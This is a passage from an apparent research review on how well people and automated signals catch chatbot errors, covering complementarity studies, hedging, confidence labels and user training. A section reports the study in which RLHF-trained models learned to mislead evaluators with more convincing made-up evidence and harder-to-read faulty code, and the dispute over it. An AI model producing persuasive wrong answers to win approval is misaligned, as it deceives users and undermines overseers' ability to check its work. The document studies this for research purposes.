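In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the models' own confidence flagged wrong answers clearly better than lay readers did, but those readers knew little about the exam subjects. The undergraduates whom Zhu and colleagues screened for mathematical ability had an AUC of about 0.84, near the top of the range for automated signals. The questions differed, but this result rules out a general claim that signals outperform people.

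In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an automated checker, both with web search, judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini was accurate. The checker ran 50 times on each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually, and the majority verdict of the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Part of the checker's lead came from the workers' inexperience, because in a later round, when the pool had more practice, individuals were right 82.7% of the time.

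People were more accurate than the checker when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the checker's 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off because it was among the best for the sentences in the study, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the checker had found, but not its verdict.

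### Why combining helps only when the errors differ

Suppose a signal flags 12 of a chatbot's 20 errors and a reader flags 10. If the reader's 10 are all among the signal's 12, using both still catches only 12. If the two are independent, the reader should find half of the eight errors the signal missed, for a total of 16. If the reader finds all eight, the total is 20. The reader finds 10 errors in every case, but adding the reader to the signal catches anywhere from zero to eight more. Flagging every answer that either one flags also adds their false alarms together, except where those overlap.

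Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They had 416 people and two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, answer 3,957 questions that test skills such as checking facts, recognising deception and spotting unsafe plans. The table compares Sonnet's answer with the most common answer among three people.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
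|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0%, because they would use people's answers for the 12.7% that only people got right. The gain over the better of the two can never exceed the smaller of the two disagreement cells:

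largest possible gain = min(share only people get right, share only the model gets right)

If people were right only where Sonnet was also right, the first share would be zero and no way of combining them could help. The researchers chose tasks that models do badly on, so the possible gain on everyday questions is probably smaller.

Combining people's answers with a model's helps only if the two make different errors and someone can decide which answer to believe. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with people's would fix errors on 12.7% of the questions and create new ones on 15.5%, so a useful method needs a signal that picks out the 12.7%. Stated confidence predicted whether a model was right with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the three people predicted whether their joint answer was right with an AUC of 0.64. None of these signals was good enough to do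 this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score and human–model pairing. Even when they used hindsight to choose the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also found little benefit. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of their questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, but combining their answers with the model's by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. In two of the three deception detection tests, people and the model made unusually different mistakes. For example, people detected manipulative social behaviour, while the model detected technical threats. Yet the model's confidence had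 an AUC of about 0.50 on the deception questions, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person.

Combining people with the checker probably worked for Jain and colleagues because the checker was less confident in cases where people still did fairly well. Their participants were also much closer to the checker in accuracy than Xu and colleagues' participants were to GPT-5-mini.

A person may still be a more useful second opinion than another model. In Shi and colleagues' study, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, but at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have given 74.9% accuracy on the held-out test questions, compared with 78% to 79% for always choosing the better of people's answers and either model's. People's errors are still far from independent of models' errors, though. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity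 under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting, and that prompting models to reason differently from people didn't reliably change this.

The people in these comparisons answered without seeing the model's answer, whereas a chatbot user has seen it. In another part of Shi and colleagues' study, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This was not a controlled comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. If the effect is real, people are much less useful as a second check after reading the model's answers.

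### What people can add

Users often have information that no signal computed from the model can contain, such as what they meant by the question or what happened when they followed the advice. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise responses that users had objected to in real conversations, with and without the user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

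A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision addressed the user's objection, which favours revisions written with the objection in view. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they planted a known error in good responses, such as a reversed cause and effect, and had a model write the comments. The larger model fixed 86% of these errors without comments and 96% with them, while the smaller model fixed 43% without comments and 78% with them.

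The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions but not the comment, and asked which was better. In the real conversations, Gemini chose the fixed revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. It could declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily prefer the faulty revision in the other cases. The label "fixed" is also uncertain here, because a human annotator's verdicts agreed only weakly with the automatic ones. With planted errors, where that agreement was good, Gemini chose the fixed revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

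A capable judge can therefore miss a fault that it recognises once someone points it out. But these users had all noticed something to object to, so the study can't show how often users notice errors.

People can also be good at filtering out a model's false alarms. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used this approach to mark claims in summaries that the source text didn't support. The researchers told a model to list every possible error, even if that produced many false alarms, and had human annotators discard them. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. The annotators could check each suggestion against the source text instead of having to find every error themselves.

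Some studies may underrate automated signals because they count an error that people missed as a false alarm by the detector. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), human reviewers rechecked summaries on which the original human labels and two AI detectors disagreed. The reviewers often agreed with the detectors, whose measured accuracy rose by 2% to 9% as a result. However, they had read the detectors' reasons, and people are easily persuaded by a model's explanation, so some of the new labels may also be wrong.

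## Can warnings, hedged wording or training help people spot errors?

A model can write "I am not sure" when its confidence is low, and there is evidence that this would help readers. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better calibrated and better at separating correct from incorrect answers when an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
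|---|---|---|---|
| **Human AUC, default wording** | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| **Human AUC, matched wording** | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| **Remaining discrimination gap** | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.092 |
| **Human ECE, default wording** | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| **Human ECE, matched wording** | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Remaining calibration gap** | 0.046 | 0.071 | −0.030 |

Matching closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. With GPT-4o mini, readers ended up slightly better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.

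But no participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. In the second experiment, people saw explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers then chose two confidence cut-offs and kept only the ratings where the wording matched the confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" anything higher. This kept roughly a third of the ratings.

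The researchers picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, so the gain over default wording was about 0.06 rather than 0.105. But the hedges these participants saw did not indicate whether an answer was correct, and people who used a chatbot with informative hedges might learn to rely on them more. The result held in a further experiment, in which 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure. Selecting ratings in the same way gave AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

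Most of the improvement probably came from the hedged wording itself, not from participants reading the explanations more critically. If GPT-3.5's confidence in its correct and incorrect answers follows bell curves of equal width, a reader who relied only on the three levels of wording would have an AUC of at most about 0.72, close to the participants' 0.694. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions still did not become more accurate.

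Asking a model to explain its doubts can also produce bad explanations. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together have the same velocity. When told to explain very briefly why it was not sure, it wrongly added that the correct answer was linear momentum.

### Hedging some answers or all of them

Zhu and colleagues tested the same idea with language models as the readers and found almost no benefit. They ranked a model's responses by its confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, and varied the share they rewrote from none to all. If hedges help by marking doubtful answers, rewriting only some responses should work best, but in most settings the best share was none or all. The best result usually beat the original wording by less than 0.02 on their measure of error verifiability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

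Differences between the readers probably explain part of the disagreement, since a hint matters more to someone who has few other ways to judge an answer. The model judges were right about 85% of the time on a sample of 40 answers to competition maths problems when they saw the explanations, so they had other ways to find errors. Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects, and hedges strongly affected their confidence.

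The two studies also based their hedges on different confidence scores. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability of the answer itself, which had an AUC of about 0.75. Zhu and colleagues used three scores. One averaged the probabilities of all the words in the response, including the explanation, which can make the score less informative. The others were the model's stated confidence and a true-or-false check on its own answer, both of which vary greatly in quality. Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to the scores, concluding that models often fail to detect their own errors.

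The choice of questions probably matters less. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many doubtful answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from each benchmark. But Steyvers and colleagues' selection did not generally raise the AUC of the models' confidence, so it can't explain why hedges based on that confidence were informative.

The two studies also measured success differently, which helps explain how hedging every answer could work as well as hedging selectively. One used the AUC, which doesn't change if a reader's confidence in every answer falls by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues' judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, which can become more accurate when judges doubt every answer more. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, 65% of its verdicts are right. If hedging makes the judge stricter but no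 better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, it might accept 80% of correct answers and 43% of wrong ones, which would make 69% of its verdicts right.

Together, the results suggest that selective hedging helps readers who know little about the subject, if the confidence score behind it is reliable. Nobody has yet tested this with people using a chatbot that hedges according to its confidence during the conversation.

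### Warnings that lower trust in everything

Hedging every answer is a general warning, like a permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Readers can't use it to tell which answers are wrong, so it may only make them doubt correct and wrong answers alike.

More specific warnings can have the same side effect. *When Should I Trust This?* cites an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a response made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Zhu and colleagues cite the same work, along with research on techniques that make people stop and think before they accept advice, and conclude that such measures reduce reliance on wrong advice without making people better at choosing which advice to rely on. A hospital or law firm might still want them, because accepting a wrong answer there can do far more harm than rejecting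 a correct one.

*When Should I Trust This?* also cites a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted and relied on a model's answers. The effects were highly sensitive to the phrasing, so a developer can't assume that two hedges with the same meaning will have the same effect.

### Adding information to the explanation

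Zhu and colleagues had more success when they rewrote explanations using information not in the original text. They tested three kinds of rewriting on responses from three small open models, without changing the final answers.

The first kind of rewrite changed only the style, by numbering the steps or making the language more formal or simpler. The second pointed out where the response and other responses to the same question disagreed. For the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, checked each factual claim in the explanation, and the rewritten text flagged the doubtful ones. The table shows how each kind changed error verifiability, which started between about 0.63 and 0.78.

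| Rewriting | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Style only** | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| **Comparison with other responses** | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| **Fact-checked claims** | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing the style made every model's explanations of grade-school maths problems harder to judge. Comparing responses made every model's answers easier to judge on both sets of maths problems, mainly by exposing wrong answers, and did not make correct answers harder to confirm. If two attempts at a calculation disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a useful sign of error.

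The same method did not reliably help with factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a factual explanation consists of separate claims that each need checking against something outside the text. A model may also make the same error in every response, leaving no disagreement to point out. The largest loss, −0.069, was on TruthfulQA, whose questions about popular misconceptions seem especially likely to produce repeated errors.

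Fact-checking helped with all three models, but the checker was so much stronger than they were that it may often have been able to answer the question correctly itself. A user with access to such a checker could ask it the question directly. The method would be more useful if a checker could catch the errors of a model as strong as itself, but this test does not show that it can. Also, only a model judged the rewritten explanations, and it reads every flag, while a person may skim past some.

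### Labels that state the model's confidence

A chatbot could display its confidence beside the answer instead of changing the explanation. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know that a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games.

In a survey of 1,000 people, 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 never did and 14 always did. They most often searched online for more information, checked the chatbot's sources or looked at what other people had said about the topic. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common methods. More than 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy.

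The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence label would mean. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the response that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already "double-checked", so she would not need to. Someone who assumes this will check less, even if the label means only that the answer has an 85% chance of being right.

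To see whether labels change people's beliefs, the researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. In half of the versions, the answer was wrong. For example, one gave the acceleration of a 2-kilogram block under a force of 4 newtons as 8 metres per second squared instead of 2.

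Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence that sounded sure or unsure. High and low confidence appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so the confidence shown was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

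| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct and incorrect answers** | 3.78 and 3.63 | 0.15 |
| **High and low stated confidence** | 3.77 and 3.62 | 0.15 |
| **Source icons and confidence bubble** | 3.79 and 3.66 | 0.14 |
| **Source icons and percentage** | 3.79 and 3.66 | 0.13 |

An arbitrary label changed people's ratings as much as the correctness of the answer did. The kind of indicator made very little difference overall, and no kind differed reliably from any other or from no indicator. If the ratings follow bell curves, the difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers implies an AUC of only about 0.55.

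From these figures, we estimate that accurate labels would double the gap in ratings to about 0.30 but raise the AUC only to about 0.59. This assumes that every correct answer has a high-confidence label, every wrong answer has a low-confidence one, and people respond to the labels as they did here. According to the paper, labels seemed less effective for medical questions, but its analysis of perceived accuracy showed no significant difference in their effect between topics.

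People might respond more strongly to confidence labels if they saw more than one answer. Participants in the screenshot experiment saw only one, so they couldn't compare a "high confidence" label with any other, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants each rated 40 answers with varying hedges. The screenshot participants also had no decision to make and little reason to study the label.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot. Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. The researchers argue from this that chatbots should state their confidence conservatively. But high confidence had also raised people's initial trust, so their trust had more room to fall.

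### Using scores over a series of answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested informative confidence scores in a preliminary study reported in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. The 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, and saw its answer and a confidence score for each question. Some saw scores from a model trained on graded answers to recognise errors, and others saw scores from the untrained model or random numbers.

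People followed the model's answer more often when the trained score was higher. The untrained scores were too close together to help people much. People largely ignored the random numbers, perhaps because they noticed low scores on answers they knew to be right. Someone who sees a single screenshot can't discover in this way that a label is worthless. However, the comparisons included only about 20 people for each kind of score, so they could have missed a weak tendency to follow random numbers.

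Confidence scores mainly helped the people who did worst on the exam, and had less effect on average accuracy. This result and the difference between Steyvers and colleagues' participants and Zhu and colleagues' model judges both suggest that confidence information is most useful to readers who know the least.

People may still lose much of the information in a good score by adjusting it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the scores of a fictitious AI lie detector. Each participant judged ten written statements, half of them false, about events such as car accidents. One version was right 89% of the time and its scores had an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw those scores reached only 0.76. The other version did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54. People who saw its scores reached 0.57, a difference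 that could be due to chance.

When the accurate detector indicated a lie, people moved its score towards "truthful" by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale, but when it indicated the truth, they moved its score towards "lie" by less than 3 points. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to change its scores more.

Loconte and colleagues also report that people's judgments differed more from the AI's accusations when the AI was more confident, and interpret this as people rejecting confident accusations. Part of this pattern could come from the scale itself, because an extreme score leaves more room to disagree. For example, someone who ignored the AI and always chose the middle of the scale would differ most from its most confident verdicts.

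The drop from 0.90 to 0.76 does not have this problem, but it may be larger than it would be with a chatbot. People usually assume that others are telling the truth, and calling someone a liar has social consequences that doubting a chatbot's claim about a river does not. On the other hand, people would rarely see a confidence score for factual answers as good as this detector's.

### Teaching people where a model fails

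Training could help people even when a chatbot gives no sign of doubt. One approach is to find the kinds of question a model often gets wrong, describe them in plain language and teach people not to rely on the model for them. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 on exam questions and found no improvement in the accuracy of people working with the model.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this was the wrong test, because someone may correctly avoid the model and then get the question wrong on their own. Steyvers and colleagues' participants often did so when they rejected an answer. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could predict when the model would fail.

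Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it.

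The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The researchers had first tried recruiting online workers, but many misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons for their choices, so the training might work less well with the general public.

The training also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not clearly fit. Even after training, the least accurate participant was right only 25% of the time.

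Poor descriptions may have contributed to these mistakes. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automated methods could rediscover known weaknesses, and had a model score how well the descriptions matched those weaknesses from 1 to 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions at that level often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked better, scoring up to 4.47.

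Even perfect descriptions can help only if a model's errors fall into patterns. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns in 4,900 school maths problems sorted by curriculum standard. They counted a standard as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong, and left out one standard on which accuracy was zero. Five standards met this test for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while only one met it for GPT-4o and accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors.

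Given these figures, a trained user who rejected every answer to the listed kinds of problem and accepted the rest would have an AUC of at most 0.69 with GPT-3.5 and 0.56 with GPT-4o, even if all the rejected answers were wrong. The actual AUC would be lower, because up to two-thirds of the rejected answers could be correct.

A user who has been taught that GPT-3.5 is weak at a type of problem still can't tell which of its answers to those problems are wrong. This training is most useful before the user has read a persuasive answer, for deciding what to look up or when to use another tool.

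### Hedging that follows the model's own doubt

Yona and colleagues propose a different goal for developers, which they call faithful uncertainty. A model should sound sure when it would give the same answer if asked again, and unsure when it would probably give a conflicting one. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 should have said it was unsure of Adam Kalai's birthday, because it gave three different dates. Hedging every answer would not meet this goal, because the wording has to reflect the model's confidence in each answer.

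The proposal is to hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them, because many are correct. Users then see every answer and can decide which are worth checking.

Yona and colleagues argue that this goal is easier to reach than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report how uncertain it is, not whether its answer is true. Developers can measure that uncertainty by asking a question repeatedly and comparing the answers. According to Yona and colleagues, current models are far from this goal and usually sound sure even when their answers vary.

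Training models to hedge more accurately is hard because the right wording depends on which questions the model can answer correctly, and that changes during training. If a training example has the model write "I don't know" in response to a question it can answer, it learns to express doubt that doesn't reflect its confidence. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its confidence. Those hedges would still give readers some information, since models make more errors on rare facts, but readers could get the same information by noticing that the subject is obscure.

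Users also need to know why an answer is uncertain. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" knows to clarify the question, while one who reads "I do not recall" knows to look the answer up. For long responses, Yona and colleagues recommend marking the specific date or line of code that is in doubt, so that the user knows which part to check.

Faithful uncertainty can't mark a model's high-confidence errors. If a model's answer is always, wrongly, that chromosome 22 is the smallest, then giving that answer without a hedge is faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only expanding the model's knowledge will remove them.

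In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. When asked repeatedly, it gives varying answers to 12 of the questions it gets wrong and 20 of the 80 it gets right. It hedges on exactly those 32, so its hedges are perfectly faithful to that variation. But 20 of the 32 hedged answers are correct, and eight of the 68 unhedged ones are wrong. Someone who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would have an AUC of 0.68.

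Zhu and colleagues' comparison of responses used much the same information, namely disagreement between answers to the same question. It helped with mathematics but not reliably with factual questions, which are the kind Yona and colleagues mainly consider. Better hedging could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. If users learn that hedging signals uncertainty, they have more reason to accept the eight unhedged errors without checking.

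## Do better models make their errors harder to spot?

As models improve, their errors become rarer and may also look more convincing. More convincing wording could lead people to miss a larger share of the errors. Rarity alone could have the same effect, even if each wrong answer is as easy to recognise as before, because readers gain less from doubting answers when fewer are wrong.

### When errors become rare

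Suppose a reader doubts 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from a weaker and a stronger model.

| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 400 | 30 |
| **Wrong answers the reader doubts** | 240 | 18 |
| **Right answers the reader doubts** | 120 | 194 |
| **Share of doubts that are justified** | 67% | 8.5% |
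| **Wrong answers the reader accepts** | 160 | 12 |

The reader's AUC is 0.70 with both models. But with the weaker model, two in three of the answers the reader doubts are wrong, compared with only about one in twelve with the stronger model. If the reader spends three minutes checking each doubted answer, finding one error takes an average of 4.5 minutes with the weaker model and 35 minutes with the stronger.

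Checking can still be worthwhile. If a missed error wastes an hour, a three-minute check saves time on average when the chance of error is above 5%. With the weaker model, even the answers the reader doesn't doubt are wrong 25% of the time, so every answer is worth checking. With the stronger model, the undoubted answers are wrong 1.5% of the time and the doubted ones 8.5%, so only the doubted ones are worth checking. The reader's judgment is therefore more useful with the stronger model, even though most of the doubts are false alarms. Doubted answers stop being worth checking only when the model is right more than about 98.3% of the time.

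But a reader who keeps finding nothing wrong may become less suspicious. Suppose they come to doubt only 5% of right answers. If their ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and they can still tell the two apart equally well, they will miss 21 of the stronger model's 30 errors (71%) instead of 12 (40%). A researcher who counted only missed errors might wrongly conclude that the stronger model's errors were more convincing.

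Greater accuracy can also outweigh a complete loss of the reader's ability to spot errors. If the stronger model's wrong answers looked exactly like its right ones, the original reader would doubt 20% of both and accept 24 errors, far fewer than the 160 they accept from the weaker model. They would be worse off only if they asked nearly seven times as many questions, or relied on the model where mistakes do much more harm.

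### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on human preferences, which can reward answers that merely look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder for people to catch. The study used two small open models, one for answering questions about long passages and one for writing programs.

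The first task had 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote.

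The researchers did not use these evaluators' verdicts for training. For the passages, they trained one version of the model on a score that imitated earlier evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a score based on chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. These evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

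| | Passages, task-specific score | Passages, general score | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators' error rate before training** | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| **Evaluators' error rate after training** | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| **False acceptance before training** | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| **False acceptance after training** | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| **Rise in approval, in points** | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

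The models' accuracy barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

A response bias toward approval can't explain it either, because evaluators would then have accepted more right answers too. If about half of the answers about passages were right, the changes in approval and error rate imply that acceptance of right answers fell by about ten percentage points with the task-specific score and rose by about two with the general one. In programming, acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

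Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which is one of the most useful signs of error. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic. One incorrect program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, using their full three minutes on the passages and slightly more time on the programs.

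An automated detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better. It had flagged flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but when Wen and colleagues adapted it for programs from their own model, it was little better than guessing.

### A disputed experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result came from bugs in the training. The software cut each passage so short that, by their account, the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The program that scored the model's arguments was never given the passage, so it could reward them only for sounding right. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

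Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general score, using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they brought back the shortened passages and the uninformed scoring, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so their experiment doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

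Their criticism is weaker for programming, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says the critics would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there. In a reply included in that version, the original researchers say that training software commonly cuts long inputs. They withheld the passage from the scoring program to imitate people with too little time to check a long text.

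The evaluators did have the passage, so the experiment still shows that models trained this way can mislead people who have the evidence in front of them. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The risk is presumably greatest when whoever scores the answers can't check them.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and false acceptance rose much less than it had with training on approval. But the arguments about passages did not become more helpful. Evaluators generally found them unconvincing and often said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer.

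### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues devised their measure of error verifiability to compare explanations from different models. A rater first judges each answer without the explanation. This divides the answers into four groups: wrong answers the rater accepted, wrong answers the rater rejected, right answers the rater rejected and right answers the rater accepted. Another judgment follows with the explanation in view, and the measure is

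error verifiability = sum of the shares judged correctly in the four groups ÷ 4

Averaging the groups gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, even when wrong answers are rare. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0 in the two groups of wrong answers and 1 in the other two, for an average of 0.5, even if the model is right 97% of the time. Grouping answers by first judgment also gives those that are hard to judge without an explanation as much weight as those that are easy. Otherwise, explanations could score well just because most answers were easy to judge.

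For example, DeepSeek-V3 was right on 95.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. When shown its explanations, raters rejected 7% of the wrong answers they had first accepted and 26% of those they had first rejected. They accepted 95% and 99% of the right answers in the other two groups. These four rates average 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all of the raters' verdicts were still correct, because the model made so few errors.

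These raters were three small language models. To see whether they could stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues compared them with the 19 undergraduates, who judged 40 answers to competition problems without calculators or scratch paper. The students were slightly less accurate with the explanation than without it, but each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference could be due to chance. The students were also already good at this task, because to be selected they had to pass a screening test that involved judging a model's solutions and finding the step containing any mistake.

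The researchers measured agreement between students and models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 without explanations, a condition in which the models could reason first, and 0.50 with explanations. But raters who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Given the accuracy of the students and the models, and with half of the answers wrong, unrelated mistakes would produce a kappa of about 0.47 without explanations and 0.43 with them. The study shows that the models were about as accurate as the students, but it gives little evidence that the same errors misled both.

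### Later training and stronger models

Zhu and colleagues used the model raters to follow two small open models through four stages of training, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of exam questions. In their detailed results, error verifiability rose between the first stage and the finished model in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.13. They nevertheless conclude that training after the first stage greatly improved accuracy but left error verifiability flat or lower.

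After preference training, which followed a stage of imitating example answers, raters accepted more of the right answers and rejected fewer of the wrong ones in all eight combinations. The rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 2 to 8 points, averaged across the two groups of wrong answers. Overall, raters became better at telling right answers from wrong in six combinations and worse in the two on grade-school maths. Preference training seems to have made explanations more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong. That is bad for users who mainly need to avoid accepting wrong answers, even where raters improved overall.

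The comparison between models is less favourable to the stronger ones. The table shows results for seven models on grade-school and competition maths. "Wrong answers rejected" is the average for the two groups of wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy, grade school | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy, competition | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo2-7B** | 75.4% | 60% | 32.9% | 81% |
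| **Llama3.1-8B** | 77.9% | 68% | 46.5% | 71% |
| **Tulu3.1-8B** | 88.2% | 64% | 48.8% | 74% |
| **Grok-4** | 92.7% | 29% | 78.7% | 62% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 95.9% | 17% | 98.5% | 15% |
| **Llama4-Maverick** | 97.2% | 33% | 90.3% | 80% |
| **Qwen3** | 97.8% | 26% | 98.0% | 9% |

On grade-school maths, raters rejected about two-thirds of the weaker models' errors and a third or fewer of the stronger models'. Size doesn't explain the difference, because one of the stronger models, Qwen3-8B, has only 8 billion parameters, about as many as each of the three weakest. The pattern doesn't always hold. On competition maths, Llama4-Maverick was right on nine problems in ten, yet its errors were about as easy to reject as those of OLMo2-7B, and its error verifiability was the highest of the seven models.

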